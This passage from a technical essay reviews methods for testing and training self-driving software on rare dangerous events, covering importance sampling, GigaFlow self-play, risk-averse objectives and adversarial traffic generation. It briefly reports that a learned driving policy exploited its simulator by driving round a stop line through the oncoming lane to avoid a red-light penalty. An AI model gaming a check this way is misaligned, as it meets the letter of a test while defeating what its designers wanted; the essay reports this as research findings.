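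The researchers then tested a real car, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two empty test tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometre highway loop and the other was an urban course called Mcity. A simulator surrounded the car with virtual traffic. The highway estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests, whereas natural traffic would have required 25 million. The urban estimate took 117 tests instead of 21 million.

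The paper bases its claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster on these figures, but they have limitations. Even 10,000 laps was too many for a university group, so the researchers replaced the detailed model of human drivers with a simplified one. The crash rates therefore apply to simplified traffic. The car received the positions of virtual vehicles by radio instead of detecting them with its sensors, so the tests covered its decisions but not its perception. The group judged precision by how much the results varied, which is reliable only if the 117 tests included every important way to crash.

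### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues say that "unbiased" means their estimates have the same average as tests in the simulated natural traffic. How close that average is to the crash rate on real roads depends on the traffic model.

The main limit of importance sampling is that it gives no information about the unseen mass. If the traffic model gives an event a probability of zero, the trained traffic will normally never produce it, since it only makes natural manoeuvres more frequent. Even if testers added the event by hand and the car crashed every time, each crash would be weighted by the likelihood ratio P(x)/q(x), which is zero, and would add nothing to the estimated rate.

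The 2023 model covered vehicles and road layout but left out weather, road works and objects on the road, so no number of tests could have included a flooded road like the one in San Antonio. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such things with more data and expert knowledge.

Errors in the probabilities of events the model does include are harder to notice. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of those crashes will be ten times too low, and running more tests won't correct it, as with the encounter models for ACAS X. Such errors are likely because the model is built from recordings of ordinary driving. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that these recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They suggest modelling traffic with a theory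 of how people with limited reasoning make decisions, so that the model can produce rare behaviour that nobody recorded.

### Adding what the recordings left out

Some later work improves only the search. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution, to extract risky episodes from natural driving data. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test traffic to the particular car under test. Both can reduce the number of tests but keep the same P.

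The Michigan group has also tried to broaden P. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator with a list of "adversities" that engineers write by hand, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. Other adversities involve jaywalking pedestrians, swerving cyclists and lane closures. The simulator adjusts the probabilities until the overall accident rate matches real statistics.

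Although the list is finite, its items can combine in ways that nobody planned. In one test, a driver cut in front of a car running Autoware, which braked to a complete stop. After the driver had gone, the car accelerated so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Both drivers' mistakes were on the list, but no one had specified their sequence or the car's slow acceleration between them. The test revealed behavior that a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed.

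Sun and colleagues estimate that Autoware's planning software crashes 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the crashes were not due to poor perception. The human figure comes from real roads and Autoware's from a simulator, so the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the simulator is calibrated. Testing a model of a human driver in Autoware's place in the simulator would be a useful check.

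The group's latest framework models a cause of driver error instead of specifying each dangerous behaviour separately. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), every simulated driver has a small probability, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This one mechanism can produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and collisions at roundabouts. It is based on studies of human crashes, which attribute about 41 per cent to recognition failures and 33 per cent to bad decisions.

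Liu and colleagues then adjust the probability of each error so that the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. If one type of error caused all rear-end crashes, and the simulator produced 8 for every 12 in the real data, the program would make that error 1.5 times as likely. In practice, one type of error contributes to several types of crash, so the program searches for the set of multipliers that minimizes the total mismatch. Crashes increase in proportion to errors only over a small range, so the program keeps each multiplier between 0.5 and 2, then reruns the simulation and repeats the adjustment.

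This corrects some of the errors in P, because crash reports include events missing from recordings of ordinary driving. But different mechanisms can produce the same crash statistics. A simulator with too many distracted drivers and too few reckless ones might match the totals for human drivers and still give the wrong crash rate for a self-driving car, which may handle one kind of driver much better than the other. The statistics also come from crashes between human drivers, so they provide little information about how people behave around a car with no driver.

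*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) suggests using near-misses as well. A simulator can extract information about crashes from a near-miss by replaying it with small changes, such as a driver who reacts half a second later. Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so this gives a better estimate from the same amount of driving. The method still requires a near-miss of the right kind to start from.

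Liu and colleagues add a separate test of basic skills, similar to a driving test, for situations that engineers can list in advance. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it, they vary the other vehicle's distance and relative speed, and try more cases where the danger is higher. A car that avoids every collision receives a certificate with a stated level of confidence. The confidence calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. KataGo's losses to slightly altered cyclic attacks are a reason to be cautious about this assumption.

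Omitting exotic events from P may change the overall crash rate very little. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that over 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, a model of ordinary vehicles and ordinary mistakes covers most crashes. But a small share of crashes can account for much of the harm. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that probability alone does not show how much a possible outcome should matter to a decision, especially when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

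## GigaFlow: learning to drive by self-play in simulation

The Michigan group built its traffic from recordings of human drivers and then made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used no driving recordings in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). In their simulator, GigaFlow, every road user is a copy of the policy in training. AlphaZero also learned by self-play, but in GigaFlow up to 150 copies share the road, each with its own destination.

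### A world made of rectangles

GigaFlow is fast because it omits almost all visual detail. It represents roads as chains of four-sided tiles, vehicles as rectangles, and other obstacles as vehicles that never move. The policy receives lists of numbers rather than camera images. These give the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, points along the lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights.

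A computer with eight graphics processors can run 38,400 of these worlds at once. Each hour it simulates 7.2 million kilometres, or 42 years of driving, for less than $5 per million kilometres. The full training run took under ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres. Average US drivers would have about 1,900 crashes over that distance, based on the Michigan group's crash rate.

GigaFlow uses eight artificial maps made for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with only 136 kilometres of lanes in total. It rescales, skews and mirrors them to produce 128 versions. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, sometimes by way of a few waypoints, and what happens on the way is unscripted.

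The same neural network controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, with pedestrians modelled as very short vehicles. It has 3 million parameters, which is small by current standards. About three times a second, it picks one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways changes in acceleration.

### Rewards that differ from driver to driver

The main parts of the reward are:

- 1 point for reaching a waypoint or the final destination;
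- a penalty of α + 0.1v for a collision at a speed of v metres per second;
- penalties for leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, and accelerating or braking uncomfortably hard;
- small rewards for following the lane and moving forward, and small penalties for reversing and for taking time.

GigaFlow draws many of the weights at random for each road user in each episode. For example, α ranges from 0 to 3. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with an α of 0 loses one point, which is no more than it gains for reaching a waypoint, while a driver with an α of 3 loses four. The weights for red lights and lane-keeping vary too, so some drivers run lights and a few drive against the traffic.

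The network receives the reward weights of the driver it controls as an input, a technique called reward conditioning. It learns to drive recklessly when the weights penalize collisions lightly and carefully when they penalize collisions heavily. After training, an operator can choose a driving style by fixing the weights. The network never receives other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to be able to handle both reckless and careful drivers.

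The simulator also adds driving errors that don't come from the drivers' rewards. Up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake hard at random moments. GigaFlow excludes these drivers' own experience from training, so the policy learns to cope with their mistakes without learning to make them.

GigaFlow limits red lights to ten seconds in training, because the policy could otherwise learn to run them. It discounts future rewards by 0.1 per cent per 0.3-second step, so waiting reduces the value of the rest of a trip. Suppose a driver expects 2 points from the rest of its trip and would lose 0.5 for running a red light. A ten-second wait would reduce the 2 points by about 0.07, so the driver would wait. A two-minute wait would reduce them by 0.66, so the driver would run the light. The policy trained with short red lights also waited at much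 longer ones in other simulators.

### Keeping the surprising moments

GigaFlow uses a standard learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. An action's advantage is how much better its outcome is than the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

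As the drivers improve, most of their experience becomes orderly driving that the critic predicts well, which is the same curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. GigaFlow therefore discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1 per cent of the largest recent ones. If the largest have been around 3 points, the threshold is 0.03. When a driver on an empty street expects 5.00 points and gets 5.01, the program drops that step because it would barely change the policy. If a van pulls out and the return falls to 2, the program keeps the step.

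On average, this filter removes about 80 per cent of steps and more than doubles the speed of training. In a shorter experiment, it also produced a better policy. GigaFlow uses the critic's errors to identify which moments matter, whereas the Michigan method needs a separate estimate of crash risk.

Late in the project, most of the remaining failures were faults in the simulator. It recorded some vehicles as leaving the road when they crossed sub-millimetre gaps between lanes, caused by rounding errors in the map files. The team had to watch crash videos to tell bugs from bad driving. When a policy fails only once in a million kilometres, bugs that appear equally rarely make up a noticeable share of the failures.

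### Why clumsy and varied copies might help

At the start of training, every driver is incompetent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show this with a test in which an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the vehicles swerve out of their lanes and crash. After a billion, they avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through. After 100 billion, all of them get through reliably. The policy therefore gets a lot of practice at near-collisions, which human drivers rarely experience and recordings rarely contain. *TerraZero* (2026), a later driving simulator for self-play, describes this as an automatic curriculum, since the traffic improves as the policy does.

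Once the clumsy phase ends, a policy surrounded by good drivers could lose the ability to handle bad ones, but the random reward weights keep producing conflicts. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) measured how many collisions involved drivers with a low collision weight in a similar training run at the University of Tartu. They drew each driver's weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of drivers were reckless, with a weight below 0.1, and about 19 per cent of pairs included at least one of them. Those pairs accounted for 49 per cent of collisions, which makes a collision about four times as likely in a pair with a reckless driver as in a pair without one.

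### Three benchmarks and 3 million kilometres

Without further training, GigaFlow's policy beat the best earlier programs on three benchmarks, most of which had been trained or designed for the benchmark in question:

| Benchmark | GigaFlow | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, based on recorded traffic in four cities | 93.8 | 92.2 |
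| Waymax, based on Waymo's recordings | 99.16 | 94.3 |

These are strong results for a policy that had never seen human driving, but some of the conditions were favourable. GigaFlow had trained on versions of CARLA's maps, and the researchers devised the combined Waymax score themselves. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls their speed, mostly by making each car accelerate until it gets close to the one in front. These cars therefore do not respond as people would.

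The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of these collisions. In most of the others, an IDM car swerved into it or the scenario began with vehicles already overlapping. But each scenario lasts eight seconds, so the benchmark contains only about 98 hours of driving, far too little to measure events that happen once in several years.

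In CARLA, 20 per cent of recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. The researchers call this a limitation of the benchmark, but a child might do the same on a real road. In GigaFlow, pedestrians follow the same policy as the cars and usually try to avoid a collision, so inattentive ones appear only when the random weights or simulated blind spots produce them.

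The best-known claim about GigaFlow is that its policy drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. The test ran in a version of the training simulator with 50 vehicles, all controlled by the same policy and set to drive safely. The researchers removed the random variation in how vehicles responded, used regular traffic lights, and had the policy make 15 decisions a second. They also added a ten-centimetre margin to each side of the vehicles as the policy perceived them.

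For comparison, the GigaFlow paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers. The simulated standard is stricter in one respect, because it counts every touch and police reports miss many minor crashes. But the human drivers had to deal with strangers, bad weather and failing brakes, while the simulated cars averaged about 20 kilometres an hour among copies of themselves. KataGo also looked very safe against itself, but it lost to opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

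### The same policy in other company

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how much a planner's performance depends on the traffic around it. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator for the same kind of training, and picked 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings in which vehicles had to negotiate with each other. They trained a planner by self-play with a simple reward with fixed weights, then placed it among different kinds of traffic. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planner caused a collision and the percentage in which it reached its destination.

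| Other vehicles | Caused a collision | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the planner | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Reward-conditioned policy, set to aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Reward-conditioned policy, set to normal | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Reward-conditioned policy, set to cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Model trained to imitate recorded drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Recorded drivers, replayed exactly | 21.2% | 63.7% |

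The planner caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among copies of itself. Aggressive traffic caused it little trouble, while cautious traffic caused the most trouble of the kinds that could react. This is probably because the planner was itself assertive, so aggressive drivers resembled those it had trained with, while hesitant drivers were unfamiliar.

The 21.2 per cent needs some caution because replayed cars cannot brake or steer to avoid the planner. They follow their recorded paths even when the planner is somewhere the original driver was not. A rule-based planner caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of the same replayed scenes, partly because it made very little progress, and it reached its destination in just 21.2 per cent of them.

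More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the planner saved at intervals over 100 billion training steps. The collision rate was near zero throughout when the planner drove among copies of itself, but it stayed about ten times as high among IDM cars and did not steadily improve. A second planner with a more detailed reward, also with fixed weights, had an even larger gap.

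This is good evidence against the idea that self-play and scale alone are enough. It is much weaker evidence against GigaFlow, which trained for ten times as many steps and varied its drivers' rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues call reward conditioning an effective but resource-intensive answer to the problem, and note that someone still has to choose the range of reward weights. Their comparison over the course of training did not include a reward-conditioned planner, so it doesn't show how much of the gap conditioning would close.

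The planner with fixed weights caused collisions with IDM cars in 1.4 per cent of 1,000 scenes chosen at random from the Waymo recordings. GigaFlow collided in about 0.4 per cent of scenes from the same recordings, including collisions caused by other drivers. The two simulators differ, so this only suggests that GigaFlow's extra variety and training helped.

Distelzweig and colleagues also combined the learned policy with a rule-based planner. The rule-based planner evaluates 15 ways to continue, and the learned policy takes over only if all of them would fail. This cut the collision rate from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent when driving among IDM cars, but the rate in replayed traffic was still 14.6 per cent.

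### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city, with random reward weights as in GigaFlow. Neither network was better on all three of CARLA's route sets. The better scores on the three sets were 30, 27 and 23 out of 100, compared with 93, 99 and 92 for GigaFlow.

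The replication was not exact. Its networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, had at most 630 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, and had never trained on CARLA's maps. One of them, a transformer, had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GigaFlow, but it lost points for taking wrong turns, getting stuck, and breaking traffic rules.

The researchers watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises but their simulator did not. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane. This avoided the penalty in their simulator, which represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised only crossing that line.

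The reward had no term for giving way at a stop line either. To test whether the policy had learned to do so anyway, the researchers set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one case. The copies had learned to settle who goes first without using the stop line. That works when the same policy drives every car, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

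The car treated pedestrians similarly. When one was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of cases. When one was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent. The reward required only that the car avoid a collision, and passing behind the pedestrian does that.

Some of the randomness clearly helped. The networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues varied each training vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without giving the policy these variations as input. A policy trained on many slightly different cars can adjust to one that wasn't in its training.

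### Maps, human habits and cameras

Other projects address particular weaknesses of GigaFlow. *TerraZero* argues that GigaFlow's maps are all synthetic and that its road users all move in the same way. It generates its own simulated driving environments procedurally. GigaFlow does vary the size and responsiveness of its road users, but even its pedestrians steer like cars and cannot step sideways.

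*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a policy trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions among IDM cars in 42.8 per cent of tests. The rate fell to 5.8 per cent with 1,000 maps and 3.2 per cent with 10,000, but was no lower with 50,000. Human recordings helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent.

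Human recordings can also teach the conventions that the Tartu policies lacked. On Waymo's test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, GigaFlow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving. That is less impressive than it looks, because a policy that never moves scores 0.50. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which diverge from human behaviour may be unable to coordinate safely with people, so it adds a reward for acting as a model trained on human driving would. This should make a policy more predictable in ordinary traffic. In an emergency that the recordings don't contain, the human model has little relevant data behind it, and a large reward for matching it could undo some of what the policy learned in self-play.

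GigaFlow's policy also receives the positions of other vehicles directly, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents Gigapixel, a fast simulator that renders images. Learning from images by trial and error still took too much computation, because processing them requires a much larger network. The project instead uses a version of DAgger, a method in which a student policy drives and a teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the student encounters. The student therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, which copying recordings doesn't teach. After a further step that adapts its perception, the policy also drove robustly on benchmarks made from real sensor data, though this is not the same as driving on a public road.

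### Events that self-play can and cannot produce

Self-play can produce rare events that consist of unusual interactions between simulated road users. For example, one driver might brake for no reason while another cuts in from the side and a third comes the wrong way. The designers don't have to think of this combination, and it has many chances to occur in a trillion steps. But its frequency depends on reward weights that they chose without fitting them to real traffic. The 3 million kilometres between incidents therefore can't be converted into even a rough crash rate for real roads.

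Self-play cannot produce an object, a physical effect or a rule that the simulator lacks. Sisask and colleagues gave their vehicles limited tyre grip, with a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. This covers dry roads but not ice, which is common in an Estonian winter. They could add ice by widening the range, but the policy could not discover it by driving longer within the original one. They would also have to add the rule about crosswalks, because the policy could not discover that through self-play either.

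A policy can sometimes handle an object that was missing from its training if something familiar calls for the same response. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked a road 156 metres ahead of a car, GigaFlow's policy chose another route. It would presumably do the same for a fallen tree or a flooded street if the car's perception system reported either as an obstruction. The robotaxi in San Antonio detected the water, but a policy like GigaFlow's would have turned away only if another part of the system had classified the water as impassable.

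## Training for rare bad outcomes: risk-averse objectives and generated hazards

Raising the collision penalty in GigaFlow can make a simulated driver more careful, but a penalty changes a policy only if the event that triggers it occurs during training. A learner can therefore mishandle a rare bad outcome because its objective gives the outcome too little weight or because its training contains too few examples. Researchers have tried to fix the first problem by changing the objective and the second by generating hazards.

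### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)]

where R is the return of an episode and q_α(R) is the α-quantile, the value that separates the worst fraction α of returns from the rest. (If many episodes tie at that value, only enough of them count to make up the fraction.)

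Here are two invented policies with ten equally likely returns each:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | −30, 4, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 9 | 2 | −13 |
| Careful | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

At 20 per cent, CVaR averages only the two worst returns, which gives (−30 + 4)/2 = −13 for the quick policy and (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 for the careful one. The careful policy therefore has the better CVaR, even though the quick one has the better average return. At 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary expected return.

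In the taxi example from the first section, where one trip in 100 meets water, the expected returns of turning back and driving through differed by 0.15. At a risk level of 1 per cent, the CVaR is 4 for turning back and −11 for driving through, a difference of 15. A risk level of 1 per cent can give a very rare outcome 100 times its usual weight.

This only helps if the learner knows about the outcome. If the table wrongly listed the chance of losing the car as one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the CVaR of driving through would be 9.79, and the risk-averse policy would enter the water too. A learner without a table must rely on its own episodes, and if none of them contains the failure, the worst 1 per cent of them will look as good as the rest.

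### Blindness to success

The standard way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, discard all but the worst fraction α, and adjust the policy to improve those. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400 episodes in their tests. With batches of that size, the learner uses 20 episodes at a risk level α of 5 per cent and four at 1 per cent.

Discarding the best episodes can also keep the learner from finding the solution. In a test called the Guarded Maze, the learner starts at a random point and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. A longer path avoids the zone.

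The toll averages 6.4 points per crossing, and the short path has the best expected return. But in the worst 5 per cent of crossings the toll averages about 76 points, which leaves a return below −60. A learner that wanders without reaching the guard or the target gets −32, and one that reaches the target by the long path gets at least −16. By CVaR at 5 per cent, the long path is therefore best, and wandering is better than the short path. *Return Capping* (2025) attributes wandering's advantage over the short path to the 32-point cap on step costs, which makes a CVaR learner less likely to settle on the short path.

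Early in training, most episodes fail. The worst 20 in a batch all have a return of −32, which is also the quantile q. The training method multiplies each episode's contribution by R − q, where R is the episode's return, so every contribution is zero and the policy stops changing. The learner took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these was among the worst 5 per cent. Larger batches do not solve this problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". They prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return, a learner with these settings has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million training steps.

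Their method, CeSoR, starts with α at 100 per cent, so that the policy learns from its successful episodes, and lowers α steadily to the target over the first 80 per cent of training. It also uses the cross-entropy method to make guards and high tolls more common, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original maze, in case the conditions that cause trouble change as the policy improves.

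The researchers also tested each change separately:

| Risk level during training | Conditions during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary expected return) | ordinary | short path |
| 5% | ordinary | fails to learn the long path |
| 5% | hard conditions oversampled | fails to learn the long path |
| lowered from 100% to 5% | ordinary | short path |
| lowered from 100% to 5% | hard conditions oversampled | long path |

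Gradual tightening alone let the learner see the long path, but only after it had learned to prefer the short one. Oversampling alone showed it more guards, but it still discarded every successful episode. In this maze, the learner needed both a different objective and different experience. Starting from a policy trained on expected return also failed, because that policy already took the short path.

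The second test was a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader chooses an action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2 per cent chance of braking hard each time, so about 4 per cent of episodes contain a hard brake. With α at 1 per cent, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent compared with the other methods. Its car kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the car trained on expected return had. The standard CVaR method stayed so far behind the leader that its CVaR was worse than the risk-neutral method's.

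In a third test, the learner rented servers to handle requests that occasionally surged. The standard CVaR method kept eight servers running all the time. CeSoR kept five and added more during surges, which gave a better CVaR and cost less on average. So some of the excess caution of risk-averse learners seems to come from how they are trained rather than from CVaR itself.

These are small problems, and the largest network had one middle layer of 32 neurons. CeSoR also needs someone to choose which conditions it can vary, such as the toll or the leader's braking, a limitation Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge. For numerical stability, the method keeps every weight between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler made a condition 50 times as common as usual, its correct weight would be 1/50, but the method would use 1/5, which is ten times too high. That error may be acceptable in training, but it would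 spoil a crash-rate estimate like those from Michigan.

### Cost limits, worst cases and shields

CVaR is only one way to make a policy more careful. The table applies it and three alternatives to the taxi at the water:

| Approach | Rule | At the water |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | maximise CVaR_α(R) | with α at 1%, turning back scores 4 and driving through −11 |
| Limit on expected cost | maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d | if C is 1 for a lost car and d is 0.001, driving through is allowed |
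| Worst case over models | maximise the minimum of E_P[R] over a set of models P | if the chance of loss is between 5% and 30%, driving through scores −53 |
| Shield | replace action a with a safe one if its chance of an unsafe result exceeds δ | with δ at 1%, the car turns back |

A constrained Markov decision process is a problem with a limit on expected cost. A taxi that always drives through water loses one car per 1,000 trips, which just meets the limit in the table. If this limit replaced the −200 penalty for losing a car, the learner would choose to drive through. The limit allows this because it applies to the average over all trips, and only one trip in 100 meets water, where the risk of losing the car is 10 per cent.

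Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to expected-cost limits because they constrain only the average. A car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, since a collision takes only one step.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used the worst-case approach to compute an aircraft policy from three models at once. CVaR is equivalent to a worst case over all models that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. In the ten-outcome example with α at 20 per cent, the worst such model gives the quick policy a return of −30 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of −13.

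A shield checks each action the learned policy chooses before it is carried out, without changing the policy itself. This requires an estimate of what the action will do, so a shield with too low an estimate of the water's depth in San Antonio would have let the robotaxi continue. A shield can also block an action that would have helped, as the altitude limit on collision-avoidance instructions may have done over the Potomac.

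Lin and colleagues replace the cost limit with a direct measure of how long a policy stays safe. Engineers first list the safe states. The chance of staying within them for n steps eventually shrinks in proportion to Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1 and depends on the policy. After 1,000 steps, Λⁿ is about 0.37 if Λ is 0.999 and about 0.90 if Λ is 0.9999. An "emergency" controller maximises the logarithm of Λ, assuming that the regular controller makes the worst possible choices. The regular controller then minimises the average running cost, using transition probabilities conditioned on staying safe indefinitely.

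They prove that their learning algorithm converges, but they assume that some policy can meet the safety requirement. Even a policy with the highest possible Λ will eventually leave the safe states unless Λ equals 1. They tested the algorithm in a grid world and in CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car drives to a goal. Both are much simpler than traffic, and CarGoal had a fixed layout, so the car was never tested on a new arrangement of obstacles.

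All of these rules need information about the hazard, from a model, a list of unsafe states or the learner's own episodes. They can change how a policy treats known danger, but they do not provide examples of danger.

### Training a driver against a plausible adversary

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains a driver together with an adversary that generates dangerous traffic. ("Long-tail" events are the many kinds that are each rare.) Training starts from real scenes in Waymo's public motion dataset, and the adversary changes how other traffic moves from there. The objective is

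max over θ of min over ψ of J(π_θ, P_ψ)

where π_θ is the driver's policy, P_ψ is the traffic produced by the adversary, and J is the driver's expected return. The driver changes θ to raise J, and the adversary changes ψ to lower it.

Earlier methods usually rewarded the adversary only for collisions. ADV-0's adversary is trained to reduce the driver's whole reward, so it can also find situations where the driver leaves the road or gets stuck at a junction.

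To keep the adversary from simply ramming the car, ADV-0 starts with a network that generates ordinary traffic. In theory, the ideal adversary chooses each path Y with a probability proportional to

P_prior(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

where P_prior(Y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic and J(Y) is the driver's return if another vehicle takes it. The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. Here is an example with invented numbers:

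| Path of the other vehicle | Driver's return | Ordinary probability | Adversary, τ = 10 | Adversary, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 50 | 90% | 68% | 4% |
| Cuts in | 40 | 9.9% | 20% | 3% |
| Swerves into the car | 0 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |

The driver practises on a mixture of situations at the higher temperature but faces the swerve almost every time at the lower one. In the experiments, very low temperatures gave poor results, probably because the adversary overwhelmed the driver before it had learned much. At very high temperatures, the adversary was little better than random variation.

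This adversary is closely related to the risk-averse objectives above. If it is penalized for departing from ordinary traffic, the driver's score against the ideal adversary, including the penalty, is −τ ln E[exp(−J/τ)], where τ is the temperature and the average is over ordinary traffic. In the example, this score is 47.2 at τ = 10 and 34.2 at τ = 5, compared with an ordinary average of 49.0. Like CVaR, the score gives bad outcomes extra weight. An adversary has the practical advantage of also producing those outcomes, so the driver can practise handling them.

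ADV-0 approximates the ideal adversary in three steps. First, the traffic network proposes several paths, and a quick geometric calculation uses the driver's recent behaviour to estimate its return for each one. The program then chooses a path to train on, usually a harmful one. Finally, it pairs up paths and trains the traffic network to prefer the path in each pair that gives the driver the lower return, while penalising changes from the original network. This last step adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. As the driver improves and its weaknesses change, the adversary changes to target the new ones.

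The estimated returns had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ones. Choosing attacks from the estimates made the adversary slightly weaker than choosing them by running every simulation in full. A driver that could react had an average return of 29.9 against the attacks chosen from estimates, compared with 27.6 against those chosen from full simulations.

### Results on attacks and real high-risk scenes

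The researchers trained drivers with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. The table gives the average percentage of scenes with a crash. CAT is an earlier method that generates attacks only to cause collisions. None of these drivers trained on SAGE's attacks.

| Test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
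| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT's attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE's attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every test, including those with attacks it had not trained on. Without the step that retrains the traffic network, its average crash rate rose from 24.0 to 25.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing harmful paths and less from learning new ones.

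In recorded traffic, drivers trained with ADV-0 completed 74 per cent of their routes on average, compared with 69 per cent for those trained only on recordings, so they do not seem to have become safer by hardly moving. When the researchers used ADV-0 to retrain PlanTF, an existing planner, its planned paths made 16 per cent more progress and their collision penalty fell by 69 per cent, but the penalty for straying from the target speed rose by 19 per cent. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and efficiency.

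The rule-based adversary was the most aggressive, but training against it did not produce the best driver. It caused collisions in 70 per cent of scenes against a learned driver, compared with 41 per cent for ADV-0's adversary, yet drivers trained against it crashed in an average of 28.7 per cent of scenes across the five tests. One explanation is that many of its attacks were impossible to avoid, so the driver learned little from them. The paper also reports that ADV-0's traffic scored about as well as that of other methods on a measure of physical realism. That measure can rule out impossible movements, but it does not measure how often people drive this way.

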